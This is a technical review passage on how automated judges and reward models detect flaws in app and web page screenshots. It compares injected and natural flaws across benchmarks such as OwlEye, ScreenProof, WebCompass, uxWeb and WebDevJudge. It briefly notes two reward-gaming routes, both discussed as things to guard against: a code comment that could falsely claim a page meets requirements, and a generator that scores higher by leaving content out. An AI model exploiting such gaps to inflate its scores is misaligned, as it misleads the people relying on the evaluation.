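For the comparison with natural flaws, Sun and colleagues used screenshots from *Owl Eyes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the OwlEye detector. The screenshots came from crowdtesting, in which many people try an app on their own phones and report problems. Three of the *Owl Eyes* authors examined 10,330 screenshots from tests run in 2015 and 2016, and all three agreed that 4,470 had a display flaw. In 47% of these, one component covered another. The others had missing images (25%), overlapping text (21%), the word "null" in place of information (6%) or a blurred screen (1%).

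Liu and colleagues attribute most such flaws to differences between devices. A layout that works on the developer's phone may break on a smaller screen or with larger text.

They also used synthetic flaws, but only for training. A script altered clean screenshots from Rico, a public collection of Android screens. It pasted a coloured block over some text, printed the text a second time with a slight offset, or replaced a picture with a broken-image icon. They added 7,820 flawed screenshots, nearly all made this way, and an equal number of clean ones to the real training data. This raised F1 on real test screenshots from 0.684 to 0.849.

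*Nighthawk* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the successor to OwlEye, used only synthetic training data. Before writing the injection rules, Liu and colleagues studied 500 real examples of each of four flaw types. Their new detector reached an F1 of 0.840 on synthetic flaws and nearly as high, 0.823, on real ones. The older OwlEye network, retrained on the same synthetic data, reached 0.753 on real screenshots, well below its earlier 0.849 with real training examples, although the mix of flaws in the test had also changed. Synthetic training can therefore work well for simple display flaws if the injections closely imitate real cases, but the outcome also depends on the model.

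### From injected flaws to real ones

Sun and colleagues gave the judges 600 OwlEye screenshots, half with flaws and half without. The judges had to decide whether each screenshot had a flaw, but not locate it. Flagging all 600 as flawed would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Judge | Flawed screens flagged | Normal screens flagged | Accuracy | F1 on OwlEye | F1 on ScreenProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 28% | 84% | 0.86 | 0.37 |
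| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 53% | 73% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 63% | 68% | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 64% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| ProofJudge | 71% | 25% | 73% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The order of the two best judges on ScreenProof reverses. Gemini 4 Argon now leads clearly, and ProofJudge has the lowest F1 of the five. Part of that fall comes from the way F1 treats clean screens:

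```
GPT-6.1 Sol:  300 found, 0 missed,  189 false alarms
              F1 = 600 / (600 + 189 + 0)  = 0.76
              accuracy = (300 + 111) / 600 = 68%

ProofJudge:   213 found, 87 missed, 75 false alarms
              F1 = 426 / (426 + 75 + 87)  = 0.72
              accuracy = (213 + 225) / 600 = 73%
```

F1 doesn't count clean screens that a model correctly passes, so GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher F1 than ProofJudge despite its lower accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon beats ProofJudge on accuracy too, by 11 points, and misses only 4% of the flawed screens. ProofJudge misses 29%, even though its training set includes null values, missing images and overlapping elements, which are among OwlEye's main types of flaw.

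ProofJudge also raised more false alarms on OwlEye's screenshots, flagging 25% of the normal ones compared with 2% of ScreenProof's clean real screenshots. Sun and colleagues collected many of their real screenshots from phone makers' websites, which tend to show polished apps. OwlEye's crowdtesting screenshots are ten years older and come from a wide range of Android apps, and the threshold that suited the first group was evidently too loose for them.

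Sun and colleagues ranked 21 judges and variants on both tests. The rank correlation between the tests was 0.58 for F1 and 0.91 for false alarms.

The 0.91 figure supports testing judges on clean pages. A judge that raises more false alarms than other judges on one set of real screenshots is likely to do so on another, although the rates can change a great deal, as ProofJudge's did. But the figure isn't evidence about injected flaws, because it compares one set of clean real screenshots with another.

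Only the 0.58 correlation relates skill on injected flaws to skill on natural ones. It suggests that judges that score high on ScreenProof tend to do well on OwlEye too, with many exceptions. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for 21 independent judges, but several of the 21 are versions of ProofJudge, so the real uncertainty is greater. The two F1 scores also measure different things, because ScreenProof requires a correct box and OwlEye requires only a verdict. More than half of the flaws in ScreenProof's main test are style flaws, which OwlEye doesn't have. The correlation might be higher if both tests had the same task and types of flaw.

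In the table above, the four general models rank in the same order on both tests, a rank correlation of 1. Adding ProofJudge, which falls from first place to last, reduces the correlation to 0. Five judges are too few to prove much, and some of the gaps are only 0.01. But this is what we would expect if a test with injected flaws ranked general models fairly and overrated a model trained on flaws from the same scripts.

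Sun and colleagues also combined four training runs of ProofJudge, keeping a finding only if at least three runs agreed on it. F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.535 on ScreenProof's injected flaws but fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on OwlEye's real ones, slightly below the score for flagging every screen. Choosing a judge by its ScreenProof score alone would therefore have favored the combined version, despite its lower score on real flaws.

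All of OwlEye's flaws come from apps that people built, and many appeared only when an app ran on an unfamiliar phone. Page generators make other mistakes, such as leaving out a feature the user asked for, and the 600 screenshots contain no generated pages. The comparison therefore tests transfer from injected flaws to the display flaws of human-built apps, but not how well these judges detect a generator's own mistakes.

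## uxWeb: broken interactions that only show when a page is used

ScreenProof has no dead buttons because its judges see only still pictures. In a test that includes them, such a judge has to guess whenever the two screenshots are identical, and it gets half of those pairs right on average. If this happens in a share d of the pairs, even a judge that makes no other mistakes can't be expected to do better than this:

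```
best accuracy = (1 - d) + d/2 = 1 - d/2
```

In a set of 200 pairs of checkout pages where 40 pairs differ only in a dead pay button, d is 0.2 and the best possible result is 160 + 20 = 180 pairs, or 90%. A judge that scored 82% on this test would have 164 pairs right, about 20 of them by luck, so it would have caught about 144 of the 160 visible flaws, or 90%.

A judge that scores one page at a time gives identical pictures the same score. If the test counts ties as errors, the limit falls to 1 - d, or 80% in this example.

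### How WebCompass breaks a button

WebCompass, the web coding benchmark from April 2026, includes 600 repair tasks in which a model has to undo injected defects. Lei and colleagues made them from a pool of 50 working prototype sites. One way they disable a button takes a single CSS property:

```
before:  #pay { background: blue; }
after:   #pay { background: blue; pointer-events: none; }
```

The button looks the same, but the browser ignores it when deciding what was clicked, so the click lands on whatever is behind it. A visitor can still pay by reaching the button with the Tab key and pressing Enter, so a tester has to use the mouse to find the fault.

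| Defect type | Typical change | Visible in a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One element covers another | Yes |
| Crowding | The space between elements disappears | Yes |
| Text overlap | Text runs into its neighbours | Yes |
| Alignment | An element leaves its row or grid | Yes |
| Colour and contrast | Text fades into the background | Yes |
| Overflow | Content exceeds a box of fixed size | Yes |
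| Sizing and proportion | An element is stretched or squashed | Yes |
| Loss of interactivity | A control stops responding | Often not |
| Semantic error | A heading becomes a plain container | Not if its styling stays |
| Nesting error | One link sits inside another | Often not |
| Missing attributes | An image loses its text description | No |

If all 11 types were equally common and the last four never showed in a screenshot, d would be 4/11 and a judge that sees only screenshots could reach at most 82% accuracy.

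Dead buttons were among the easiest defects to repair. The three strongest models fixed them reliably, along with nesting errors and overlapping text. All three did worst on semantic errors, followed by crowding and missing attributes. Lei and colleagues attribute this to having to infer the designer's intent. For example, a missing heading tag breaks nothing, so a model can only tell that the text should be a heading from its role on the page.

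The overall repair scores, out of 100, are lower than this might suggest:

| Model | Corrects the root cause | Keeps interactions working | Matches the original's look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 87 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 87 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 | 86 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 79 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27 | 69 | 47 |

Nine of the 11 defect types don't change how the page behaves, so a model scores well in the middle column mostly by not breaking anything new. The column therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles dead buttons. All five models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

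The models also had the code, where `pointer-events: none` on a pay button is easy to spot. A generator is unlikely to write that line by accident, and more likely to leave out the click handler or call a function it never wrote. A judge trained on the WebCompass version could learn to look for that one property and miss these natural faults, just as a judge of AUV-Bench's code could learn to look for the odd font weight. Testing the running page avoids this shortcut, because a click that does nothing looks the same whatever the cause.

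### Recording what a click does

A judge can learn that a button is dead without operating the page itself. In *RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark for building websites from visual references, a program clicks on the page and the judge receives screenshots and measurements. One measurement is the number of changes a click makes to the DOM, the browser's internal list of everything on the page. For a dead pay button, that number would normally be zero. The judge can't see the source code because it could contain a comment saying that the page meets the requirements.

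A count of DOM changes isn't enough to show that a button works. A rotating banner changes the DOM whether or not the button works, and a pay button that starts an endless loading animation changes it too. *WebWorld* (2026), a system that repairs pages in repeated rounds, therefore replays the interaction before accepting a repair. It found that a vision model alone accepts pages that look improved but fail on replay, and pages whose state changed independently of the repair.

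A testing agent can miss a button when it clicks and wrongly report that the page is broken. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) instructs its agent to check its coordinates and retry a failed action up to twice before reporting a bug. After three failures, the agent must also consider whether its own strategy was wrong. *HTMLCure* (2026) deals with generated pages that look acceptable at first but fail in use. Its tester starts with controls such as "Start" or "Submit", then tries every feature the user asked for.

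Dead buttons also differ in how much harm they do. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) deducts at least 2 points for a dead "buy" button in an online shop, which it classes as a critical fault. It deducts 1 point each for most other core elements that don't work, and counts a dead help button as a lesser fault.

### Clones that work and copies that don't work as well

In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that explores a website before scoring it. They needed sites that the judge could use without creating accounts or buying anything. Their dataset, uxWeb, contains 879 working clones of well-known sites and 1,707 versions with injected usability flaws.

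The clones imitate 137 real websites. A coding agent running GLM 4.7, an open model, received a bare project and the name of a site. It had to think of everything a visitor might want to do there, build it with invented data and repeat until it had no more ideas. The instructions forbade visible links or buttons that did nothing, and the agent had to scan for them at the end. It also listed the "flows" it had built, such as searching for a room and booking it.

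An agent created each flawed version from a clone and its list of flows, with instructions to violate one of eight usability principles. It could make changes such as adding or deleting parts of the interface, but had to make the site less usable "while not breaking the website". The flaws are therefore probably more often obstacles than completely dead buttons. One illustration shows a clone of Walmart's job search site beside four damaged versions.

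The following examples apply the eight principles to an imaginary bookshop with the checkout page from the first section:

| Principle | Possible violation | Visible in a screenshot of the first page? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "Continue" is a blue button on one page and a grey link on the next | No |
| Feedback | The pay button places the order, but nothing on the page changes | No |
| Dialog (a task has a clear end) | After payment the home page appears, with no confirmation | No |
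| Error prevention | The form accepts a card that has expired | No |
| Control | A newsletter pop-up can't be closed | Only if it opens at once |
| Reversal | An item can't be removed from the basket | Perhaps, as a missing link |
| Memory | The next page asks for an order number shown only on this one | No |
| Hierarchy | The pay button is tiny and sits below a huge advertisement | Yes |

The feedback flaw is worse than it sounds. A customer who sees no response may click again and pay twice.

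Gao and colleagues checked the labels on a sample of 47 sites. The raters agreed unanimously that the flawed version was less usable in 75% of cases, and at least two thirds of them recognised the intended type of flaw in 73%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of unanimous agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. The other labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a single dissenting rater prevents unanimity. But the check is less reassuring than UIClip's, in which 91 of 100 random copies looked worse than their originals. An agent that has to violate a principle while keeping the site working will sometimes make a change that people hardly notice.

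### Fifty actions and a score

The trained judge, uxCUA, is a computer use agent, a model that views a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. It can't read the HTML. Its instructions allow it 50 actions and direct it to list the site's most important goals, then work through at least three flows that cover them. At each step it receives a new screenshot, notes what it observes and chooses the next action. It keeps the last five screenshots and a written history.

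In the bookshop, the agent might search for a novel, put it in the basket and fill in an address. If the pay button doesn't work, the screenshot after the click looks the same as the one before. The agent may wait, click again and note that the page seems stuck.

When the agent stops or runs out of actions, a second prompt has it list the problems, rate each as major or minor, and support each with a quotation from its own notes. Repeated remarks about waiting for a page to load count as a warning sign, because the feature may not exist. The agent then gives a score from 0 to 100, which should be the probability that an average user can complete the site's most important flows.

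The score depends on both exploration and judgment, and either can fail. On the real Craigslist site, uxCUA searched for an iPhone, opened a listing and looked through its photos. It then clicked "prev" to return to the search results, but this opened a different listing. The correct link was an upward arrow between "prev" and "next", and uxCUA never got back to the results. Its final report called the navigation inconsistent or unreliable and gave the site a score of 65. The easily overlooked arrow is arguably a usability problem, but the report described a different one.

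Exploration is also slow. Each step takes about five seconds, so a full session lasts a little over four minutes. Testing 16 candidate pages one after another would take more than an hour, which is a serious drawback if the score is used as a reward during training. By comparison, UIClip needs a single pass through a small network.

### Why 100 and 0 are the wrong targets

Gao and colleagues needed a target score for each site to train the agent. Clean clones also have flaws, so scoring every clean clone 100 and every flawed one 0 would have been inaccurate. Two of the researchers later checked 69 problems that uxCUA had reported on clean clones and confirmed 42. Each had examined five clones, so the clones averaged at least four real problems each.

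A pair shows only that the clean clone is better than the flawed version, which doesn't justify fixed target scores of 100 and 0. If the target for the clean clone were 100, an agent that found four real problems in it and scored it 70 would get a lower reward than one that missed all four and scored it 95. If the target for the flawed version were 0, one awkward form in an otherwise working site would have to count as total failure.

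So Gao and colleagues fix only the gap. The agent tests each site many times, and the average scores of the clean and flawed versions serve as starting points. If the clean version already leads by a chosen margin m, both averages become the targets. If it doesn't, the rule moves them the same distance from their midpoint until the gap equals m. With averages of 62 and 60 and a margin of 10:

```
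midpoint        = (62 + 60) / 2 = 61
clean target    = 61 + 10/2     = 66
flawed target   = 61 - 10/2     = 56
```

If the agent's scores averaged 75 for the clean site and 60 for the flawed one, they would stay as they are. If the agent had the order wrong, with 55 for the clean site and 65 for the flawed one, the scores would be swapped, making the targets 65 and 55.

The reward for each test run depends on how close its score is to the target. Suppose three runs on the clean site score 55, 62 and 69, an average of 62, and the target is 66. The run that scored 69 is closest, so it gets the highest reward. If three runs on the flawed site score 54, 61 and 65, an average of 60, and the target is 56, the run that scored 54 gets the highest reward. The agent then trains on those two runs, including the clicks and notes that led to the scores. In practice, Gao and colleagues used a margin of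 15 points, which they chose by trial.

The rule doesn't measure how one website compares with another, a weakness it shares with UIClip's pairwise objective. The midpoint of 61 comes from the untrained agent and training doesn't change it, so if the agent starts out scoring travel sites too high, it will continue to do so. The fixed margin also treats all flaws alike, so a broken pay button and a slightly confusing menu must each lower the score by at least 15 points.

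### A filter that may remove dead buttons

Gao and colleagues ran the agent up to 24 times on each training site and collected 37,281 runs. Many were useless because the agent kept clicking in the wrong place or went back and forth between two screens. They rated each run with a formula:

```
quality = share of distinct screens
          x (1 - share of steps with no visible change)
          x (1 - share of clicks with no visible change)
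```

Gao and colleagues kept only runs with a quality of at least 0.07 and at least 30 steps. About a fifth of the runs, 7,895, passed. They also dropped every site with fewer than three passing runs, assuming its code was faulty.

This filter has a side effect. A click on a dead button produces no visible change, so a broken site lowers the quality of every run, however well the agent behaves. With made-up but plausible numbers:

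```
working site:        0.5 x (1 - 0.4) x (1 - 0.3) = 0.21    kept
several dead buttons: 0.3 x (1 - 0.6) x (1 - 0.6) = 0.05    dropped
```

The formula treats a button that the cloning agent left unfinished the same as one that the injecting agent broke on purpose. The training set may therefore contain few of the flaws that most need an interactive judge. Feedback flaws could also be underrepresented, because a missing response leaves the screen unchanged too. Comparing the mix of flaw types before and after the filter would show how strong the effect is.

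Gao and colleagues kept the run with the highest reward from each remaining site, which left 631 runs. They split these into 27,493 short examples and trained EvoCUA, an open agent with 8 billion parameters, to imitate them.

### Results on clones

The test has two parts. For the first, which covers injected flaws, Gao and colleagues took 30 clean clones of different websites and four flawed versions of each. For the second, designers compared pairs of undamaged clones that the same model had made from the same prompt. They had to open and explore both sites before voting, and could declare a tie if they couldn't decide. They rated 510 pairs, 115 of which belonged to the test set.

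| Agent | Injected flaws: AUC | Injected flaws: pairs right | Designers: AUC | Designers: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA (before training) | 0.381 | 32.2% | 0.522 | 43.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.436 | 37.5% | 0.592 | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.521 | 49.2% | 0.588 | 52.2% |
| uxCUA | 0.632 | 46.7% | 0.607 | 53.0% |

AUC, the main measure, shows how well the scores separate preferred sites from rejected ones. It is usually the probability that a randomly chosen preferred site scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so a perfect judge gets 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Gao and colleagues describe theirs as the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would give the share of preferred sites, which is 0.2 when each clean clone has four flawed versions and every site counts once. But they treat 0.5 as chance, and the average scores support that. The two agents with an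 AUC below 0.5 scored the clean clones lower on average than the flawed ones, and the two above 0.5 scored them higher.

By this measure, training raised the result on injected flaws from 0.381 to 0.632, a large improvement, but the test is small. With 30 clean and 120 flawed sites, guessing would produce an ordinary AUC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases. uxCUA is just above that range and EvoCUA, the untrained agent, is at its lower edge, so EvoCUA may not have preferred flawed sites. Each site also had only one test run, so a clean clone could lose all four of its comparisons if the agent got stuck on it.

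The pairwise results are less favourable. On injected flaws, uxCUA scored the clean version higher in 46.7% of pairs, fewer than Kimi K2.5 and no better than guessing. Ties may explain this, since if a quarter of the pairs had tied and counted as errors, 46.7% would correspond to 62% of the remaining pairs. Missing scores also lowered the result, because Gao and colleagues counted each one as a vote for the other site. Either way, the clean clones scored only about 6 points higher on average, well short of the 15-point margin in training.

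For a reward model, results on the pairs matter more than the AUC, because the AUC also gives a judge credit for ranking a clean hotel site above a flawed job site.

The problems that uxCUA reports are more convincing than its scores. Across clean and flawed clones, the two authors confirmed 259 of 371 reports, or 70%. Nearly half of the reports were about feedback, and fewer of these were correct (113 of 184, or 61%). Gao and colleagues note that the agent sometimes misses a target and reports its own mistake as a flaw of the site. Requiring several attempts, as in the rule described above, might remove some of these errors.

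### Two similar numbers

Gao and colleagues trained uxCUA on both injected flaws and designers' preferences, so its similar AUCs on the two (0.632 and 0.607) don't show how much skill on injected flaws carries over to designers' preferences. Measuring that would require training an agent on injected flaws alone and testing how well it predicts the designers' choices.

EvoCUA already scored 0.522 on the designers' pairs before training. Training raised that by 0.085, about a third of its 0.251 gain on injected flaws. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, scored 0.592 on the designers' pairs despite scoring 0.436 on injected flaws. It chose correctly on 58 of the 115 designers' pairs, compared with 61 for uxCUA. So an agent can do badly on injected flaws and still predict designers' preferences about as well as one trained to find those flaws.

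Part of the difficulty is that the designers often disagreed about which clone was better. Their alpha was 0.308, lower than BetterApp's 0.37, and by the same reasoning even a perfect judge would match only about 78% of individual choices. The clones have natural flaws, which the model introduced by accident when it wrote them. But a designer may prefer a clone for its layout or colours, so we can't tell from a vote whether a dead button decided the choice.

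None of these results shows how accurately uxCUA scores real websites. Gao and colleagues trained and tested it mainly on clones, which they acknowledge are less polished than real sites and may not cover the full range of their usability problems. The Craigslist session was an informal demonstration on one site, with no known flaws to check the score against. A site with millions of visitors is unlikely to have a dead pay button for long. Its remaining problems are more like Craigslist's small arrow, which works but is hard to find.

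## Designers improving generated pages instead of degrading good ones

In their 2025 designer study, Wu and colleagues had designers improve pages that a generator had written. In each pair, the improved page was preferred and the original was rejected. The flaws came from the generator, so the researchers didn't have to choose which flaws to add, as they would when degrading good pages. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used the reward models to train page generators.

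All the reward models started from UIClip, the scorer trained on random style changes to web pages. Wu and colleagues had suggested in the original paper that UIClip could be used to reward a generator, but left this to future work. The designer study therefore also shows how a scorer trained on injected flaws performs on a generator's output.

### Choosing the pages

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open code model, wrote 32 pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip scored all 6,400 pages, and the team kept the best eight for each description so that designers would not spend time on obviously bad ones. The remaining flaws were natural, but they were not a fair sample of the generator's mistakes, because the team had already removed the pages UIClip scored lowest. The team also told the generator not to use JavaScript, so the study doesn't cover buttons whose code fails.

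Twenty-one designers at a large technology company took part. Their experience ranged from two to more than 30 years. In a one-hour session, each designer gave feedback using four methods, spending 10.5 minutes per method.

### Four kinds of feedback

**Ranking.** The designer saw two pages for the same description and picked the better one. If both were poor, the designer picked the one that was a better starting point for repairs. The chosen and rejected pages formed the pair. Since the designer didn't improve either page, this method served as the baseline.

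**Comments.** The designer wrote a list of criticisms of one page. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B then rewrote the page's HTML to address them, and the rewritten page became the preferred one.

When sketching, the designer drew boxes or points on the screenshot and attached a remark to each. A program matched each box to the HTML element it overlapped most, and Qwen2.5-Coder received the remark with that element's code. These remarks tended to be more specific than comments, for example "make this text larger" rather than "the screen has poor information hierarchy".

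**Revision.** The team converted the page into a file for Sketch, a design program, and the designer edited that file. The pair consisted of preview images of the file before and after editing. Using previews for both images stops a model from learning to distinguish a browser's rendering from Sketch's. But a designer may also have fixed faults that the conversion introduced.

| Feedback | Pairs | Designer's time per pair | Researchers chose the same page |
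|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Revision | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% |

Sketching was faster than commenting because designers could point at an element instead of describing it. They also made more remarks per page when sketching, an average of 2.7 compared with 1.9 when commenting.

Pairs made from comments and sketches are labeled according to how they were made, just as degraded pairs are. The designer never saw the rewritten page, so the label assumes that Qwen2.5-Coder interpreted the feedback correctly and applied it without making anything else worse. The model had to return the whole page's code each time, so it could easily have changed other parts of the page.

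### Who agreed with the designers?

The last column of the table comes from six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction. They chose the better design in each pair without knowing which page was preferred or which kind of feedback had produced it. No other designers judged the pairs, so these figures don't measure agreement between designers.

The six evaluators made 695 judgments, about 174 for each kind of feedback, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Agreement on comments was barely better than guessing, and the difference between comments and sketches could be chance. Revision stands out more clearly, but its roughly 174 judgments cover at most 64 pairs, so many are repeats and the real margin of error is wider.

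One way to read the percentages is to suppose that the researchers recognised the designer's choice for certain in some pairs and guessed in the others:

```
agreement = f + (1 - f) / 2
f         = 2 x agreement - 1

ranking     about 0%
comments    15%
sketches    27%
revision    52%
```

On this reading, an outsider could reliably see an improvement in only about half of the revisions and a quarter of the sketch-based rewrites. By comparison, 91 of 100 random copies in UIClip's training data looked worse than their originals. The two checks used different methods, but the gap makes sense because damaging a page is easier than improving it.

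### UIClip inside the reward models

Wu and colleagues started from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human preferences. It was probably the version from the first training stage, because its file name refers to degraded websites but not to pairs.

They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, changing only the last layer of the network so that it would not memorise the few examples. In place of the Bradley-Terry loss they used one with a fixed margin:

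```
loss = max(0, s_rejected - s_preferred + 0.01)

preferred 30.5, rejected 30.0:   loss = 0
preferred 30.0, rejected 30.5:   loss = 0.51
```

Once the preferred page scores 0.01 higher than the other, the pair no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry loss in the first case would still be 0.47, so training would keep pushing the scores apart.

The designers had seen only the top eight pages for each description, so their pairs contained few really bad pages. The team therefore drew extra pairs from all 32 pages and used UIClip's scores to label the better page in each. Each training example had a 50% chance of being one of these extra pairs. Training ran for 100 steps of 32 pairs each, so about 1,600 of the 3,200 examples had UIClip's labels. The other 1,600 or so came from designers, so the model saw each of the 181 sketch pairs about nine times.

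UIClip also needed a correction for generated pages. To its usual two texts, for a well-designed and a poorly designed version of the page, the team added a third reading "poor design. empty screen":

```
score = s_good - 0.45 s_poor - 0.05 s_empty

full page:          30 - 0.45 x 28 - 0.05 x 24 = 16.2
nearly blank page:  30 - 0.45 x 28 - 0.05 x 34 = 15.7
```

The scores in the example are invented, but the weights are the ones Wu and colleagues chose by trial on a few screenshots. They say the third text represents empty or overly simple pages, but don't explain why they needed it. A likely reason is that a nearly blank page has no clashing colours or crowded text, so a scorer that mainly detects such damage may barely penalise it, and a generator could raise its score by leaving things out.

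### Training the generators

A generator has to learn from code, but a designer's edited picture has no HTML, so the edits were used to train it indirectly, through the reward model. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote about 400,000 new pages for 11,600 descriptions, the reward model scored their screenshots, and the generator learned to prefer the highest-scoring page for each description over a random one. The human part of the reward came from less than four hours of sketching by designers.

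Six researchers from the team then compared screenshots from six versions of the generator, without knowing which version had made each page. They used 210 new descriptions and made 405 comparisons.

| Generator's reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen2.5-Coder) | Baseline |
| UIClip alone | Better than the baseline |
| UIClip and rankings | Last of the six |
| UIClip and comments | No clear improvement |
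| UIClip and sketches | First of the six |
| UIClip and revisions | Better than the baseline |

Each generator appeared in about 135 comparisons, so its overall win rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. Any two generators were compared directly only about 27 times, so the margin for a pair is 19 points. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle.

Wu and colleagues suggest that sketches beat revisions because there were nearly three times as many sketches, which made up for their less reliable labels. Rankings did poorly even though they outnumbered sketches almost six to one.

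In a second round, the team used the sketch-based reward model to train two other generators, the small Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder 30B, and both improved. The trained Qwen3-Coder came first, ahead of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the study first appeared in September 2025. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal, since Qwen3-Coder without this training clearly beat the best version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

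### What UIClip contributed

The result for UIClip alone is evidence that training on injected flaws partly transfers to natural ones. The scorer had learned from random damage to existing websites, yet using it to select among generated pages improved the generator. The task was fairly easy, however, because the highest-scoring of 32 pages only had to be better than a random one.

The rankings result shows that human labels can undo that benefit. The ranking-based reward model started from the same version of UIClip and trained on the same share of UIClip-labelled pairs, but the generator trained with it did worse than the original. If the six researchers' judgments are a fair guide to quality, the scorer learned more from random style changes than from 1,063 choices by professional designers.

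The designers' contribution to the success with sketches is less clear, because UIClip also selected the pages they saw, provided the starting weights and labelled half of the training examples. The study didn't include a reward model trained from ordinary CLIP on the sketch pairs alone, which would show whether the designers' feedback works without degraded pages. It also didn't include a model trained for the 100 extra steps on UIClip's labels only, so some of the gain over UIClip alone could come from the extra training on generated pages. The second round doesn't help answer this, because it left out UIClip alone as a comparison.

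It is also unclear how much the rewriting model itself contributed. Qwen2.5-Coder might have improved many pages if simply prompted to make them better. Comparing such rewrites with the ones based on designers' remarks would show what the remarks added.

### Is a revision just one designer's taste?

A designer who revises a page may just move it closer to their own style. If so, the label would be as subjective as a ranking, and a reward model trained on it would learn the habits of 21 people at one company. Peng and colleagues, who collected 12,000 comparisons of generated screens, argue that averaging over many people describes individual preferences poorly.

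Wu and colleagues reply that different fixes need not contradict each other. In their example, the total on a checkout page is hard to find. One designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. The designers could disagree about which new version is better, but both can accept that each is better than the original, and the revisions record only that. A ranking may also compare two pages that both hide the total, in which case neither choice records the problem.

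The 76.1% agreement supports this argument. If the revisions had reflected only personal taste, the researchers should have preferred them about half the time. The other pairs probably still reflect some taste, and people who work in interface design may share conventions that ordinary visitors don't. Having each designer judge the others' revisions would have been a stronger test.

The comparison of generators provides weaker support because members of the research team judged both the pairs and the finished pages. If the designers had a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share, the researchers would disagree with the rankings and also dislike the pages from a generator trained on those rankings. The labels would then look noisy even if they accurately recorded what designers like. Only a panel of designers could determine whether the labels are noisy or the researchers simply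 have different taste.

### Damage or improvement?

| | Degrading pages for UIClip | Improving pages in the designer study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | A script | A designer, or a model following a designer's remarks |
| Number of pairs | About two million | 397 |
| Designer's time per pair | None | 1.2 to 3.5 minutes |
| Evidence for the labels | 91 of 100 copies looked worse | Researchers chose the improved page in 57% to 76% of cases |
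| Flaw in the rejected page | Injected, from a fixed list | Natural, in pages that passed UIClip's filter |
| Record of the flaw | Names of the functions | Written remarks, except for revisions |

At the speeds in the study, designers would need about 20,000 hours to make a million sketch pairs and more than 57,000 hours to make a million revisions. Improvement can't replace injection at that scale, but the study suggests it doesn't have to, because a few hundred pairs can adjust a scorer already trained on degraded pages. Designers then spend their time on flaws the scorer has missed.

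The rejected pages contain only the mistakes one generator made in 2025, and a newer generator will make different ones. The sketch-based reward model did help Qwen3-Coder, but Qwen3-Coder comes from the same family as the generator that made the pages. Because these pairs rely on screenshots, they also miss broken interactions, as UIClip's pairs do.

Like degraded pairs, improvement pairs compare two versions of the same page, while a reward model has to compare independent designs. Of the four kinds of feedback, only the rankings compared independent designs. The sketch-based model still did this well enough to improve three generators. But the pairs that UIClip labelled also compared independent designs, so the model may have learned to do this from them rather than from the sketches.

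## How judges fare on pages that real generators made

Degraded pairs are a substitute for the pairs a reward model has to rank in practice, in which models wrote both pages independently for the same request. *WebDevJudge*, a benchmark from October 2025, contains 654 such pairs, and people compared the pages in each one.

### Where the pairs come from

The pairs come from WebDev Arena, a public site where visitors describe a page, two models write it and the visitor votes. The team behind the benchmark started from 10,501 votes and discarded most of them:

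| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All votes | 10,501 |
| Repeated requests removed | 6,730 |
| Only clear, safe requests that need interaction | 2,460 |
| Only pages that load properly | 1,713 |
| Sample for labelling | 700 |
| Manual checks | 654 |

The loading check removed 30% of the remaining pairs because they included a page that was blank, crashed or needed an unusual software library. Failing to load is the worst natural flaw and probably the easiest to judge, so the benchmark is harder than a generator's raw output would be. The request check kept requests that imply several interactive features, such as a request for a chess game. This puts judges that see only a screenshot at a disadvantage.

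The visitors' votes were poor labels. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs again, with ties allowed. They agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original votes 53% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 91% and 77%. The annotators rarely chose opposite winners, but they often disagreed about whether a pair was a tie.

To reduce this disagreement, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each request into a checklist of about 30 yes-or-no items covering the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. With a checklist, agreement rose to at least 90% on 50 test pairs, and it was 89.7% on a sample of the final labels. The annotators, who were team members, were also told to put working features ahead of looks (unless the request was about design) and to avoid ties where they saw an important difference. Part of the high agreement therefore comes from a shared definition of "better".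 The labels measure how fully a page meets the request, which isn't quite the same as how much a visitor would like it. In the final labels, 545 pairs had a winner and 109 were ties.

### Code, screenshots and running pages

The judges compared the two pages from their code, from a screenshot of each page's first view, or from both:

| Judge | Screenshots | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
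| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Guessing among three answers would match 33% of the labels, and people doing the same task matched 84.6%. All five judges did better with code than with screenshots, and adding screenshots to the code raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

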